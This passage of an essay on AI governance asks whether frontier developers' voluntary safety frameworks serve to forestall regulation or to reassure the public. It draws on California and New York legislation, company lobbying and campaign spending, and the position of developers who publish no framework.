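The compliance documents will last as long as the laws do, whatever anyone believes about them, so we don't need ideology to explain why they survive. We do need to explain why the voluntary frameworks survive. If companies had valued these mainly as a way to prevent legislation, they could have let them lapse once legislation arrived, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept revising theirs. This is some evidence against the theory that they wrote the frameworks to forestall law, but it doesn't show whether a company uses its framework to make decisions or to reassure customers and staff.

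### Whose standards became law

The American laws largely require what the leading companies were already doing. In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. New York's legislators used almost the same words. Company practice was also a point of reference in Europe, where *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set passages from companies' published documents beside the safety measures in a draft of the code.

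Legislators had tried to go further. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act had a similar ban when the legislature first passed it in June 2025. Hochul signed the act, including the ban, into law that December on condition that it be amended, and the amendments removed the ban the following March. In an analysis, the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

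Amendments weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept companies' assessments of their internal use of AI from the public. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Many data workers are contractors, so the change excluded people who might see dangerous or dishonest practices while training a model.

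This history fits two theories that predict opposite effects. Karnofsky expected voluntary safeguards to make laws easier to pass, and the findings in both states suggest that they did. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model implies that voluntary measures also weaken the case for anything stricter, and the stricter rules did not survive in either state. But the governors gave other reasons. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". Hochul complained that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Neither reason implies that the companies' own frameworks were good enough. Still, politicians don't always give their real reasons, and technology companies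 had lobbied hard against SB 1047.

The laws also followed the frameworks in leaving out most questions of work and ownership. California and New York define a catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident, so mass unemployment would not qualify. Two provisions come closer to Marx's concerns. New York requires a large developer to tell the state who owns it, including anyone with at least 5 per cent of a privately held company. SB 53 sets up a fourteen-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would ideally belong to the University of California, and reserves three of the group's seats for representatives of labour organisations. The plan depends on legislators voting money for it, and it wouldn't change who owns Anthropic or OpenAI. But it shows that an AI safety law can raise the question of ownership, which no company's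 framework had done.

### Bills, lobbying and campaign money

A company that wanted its framework to replace law would be expected to oppose laws that would make the framework enforceable. Companies differ in how they have responded to such laws.

| Developer | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | European code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Signed |
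| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Not a signatory |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill | Signed the safety chapter only |

OpenAI had already published a commitment not to deploy models above a certain level of risk when it opposed SB 1047, which would have put a legal duty behind promises of that kind. It argued that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate the most dangerous models. A company could also oppose the bill without wanting to break its own promises, because the bill provided for outside audits and for lawsuits over serious harm, which the frameworks did not. Similarly, Meta has published a framework, but its name is missing from the European Commission's list of signatories.

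The companies were closer together on SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European code or an agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared OpenAI some duplicate work, and perhaps some duties that only California imposed.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is the clearest evidence against the claim that frameworks serve to forestall law. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic welcomes restraint, because the company praised the law for formalising "achievable" practices that responsible developers already followed. The law therefore added little to Anthropic's burden, while it placed the same duties on less careful competitors. The Staffordshire potters had also asked for a law that would bind their rivals. One difference is that large potteries could gain when compliance costs ruined small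 ones, whereas Anthropic wanted small developers exempt.

Anthropic's proposal for a federal law has the same limits. It would ban companies from lying about complying with their frameworks, but the standards would be "flexible" and "lightweight", and none of the proposal's main points would let an official stop a release.

Campaign money shows more about priorities than endorsements do, because endorsements are free. Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates opposed to strict state regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20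 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Brockman's money was his own, so it isn't proof of what OpenAI wanted. But donors would have had less reason to spend $100 million on elections if they thought safety frameworks had already satisfied politicians. The spending suggests that some industry leaders expected the demand for regulation to continue. Anthropic's gift is a somewhat costly signal in the other direction, but it could also serve the business, since stricter rules would burden Anthropic's rivals and the gift itself may please customers and staff who care about safety.

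Bills that would let someone outside the company stop a release are a harder test of the companies' support for regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting such a power in September 2026, together with a duty of care for AI companies. The same draft would override state AI laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a House draft from June would also override them, for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A company that says it supports a federal standard may therefore want a stronger rule than SB 53, or may just want SB 53 overridden.

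Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the Senate talks soon ran into disagreements over how far to go. In October, a leaked Anthropic bill provoked a backlash and put the company on the defensive, according to Gold's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026). To judge any of these positions, voters would need to know which clauses each company asked legislators to add or remove.

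### Companies that publish no framework

If deployment depended on the reassurance that frameworks give, companies without a framework should struggle to find customers. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The following July, the institute was still urging those three companies and Mistral to publish a full framework. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised at Seoul to do so by February 2025.

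American companies have nevertheless widely adopted Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called very good, fast and cheap. A business choosing software to answer customers' questions may care more about those qualities than about the developer's policy on biological weapons.

Mistral is a less clear case than the others. It has signed the European code, under which a company can follow strict rules that only officials have seen. Such rules could restrain the company and perhaps satisfy officials, but they could hardly persuade the public to accept a product.

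Defenders of the ideology reading can reply that these companies benefit from trust that others built. If frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI persuade people that the industry has the dangers under control, Alibaba benefits without publishing anything. This is plausible because people often form one opinion of a whole industry. But there are other explanations. Customers can download many Chinese models and run them on their own computers, which removes some worries about privacy and control. A customer may also trust the American cloud service that hosts the model, or think that a model somewhat behind the best ones is less dangerous.

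The early history of chatbots helps to test the reply. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by most estimates it had about 100 million users within two months. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, so those early users could not have been relying on trust created by a framework. At least for the models of that time, the public did not need a framework to accept deployment.

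Developers may have to do more to justify selling their models as the models become more capable. Few people in 2022 thought a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended company. A developer that announces such abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra, has to explain why it is selling the model anyway, and a framework provides the explanation. If this account is right, companies without a framework should either publish one or begin to lose customers as their models approach the same thresholds. If their models reach those thresholds and their sales keep growing without one, it will be hard to argue that deployment depends on frameworks, unless their customers are relying on other companies' promises.
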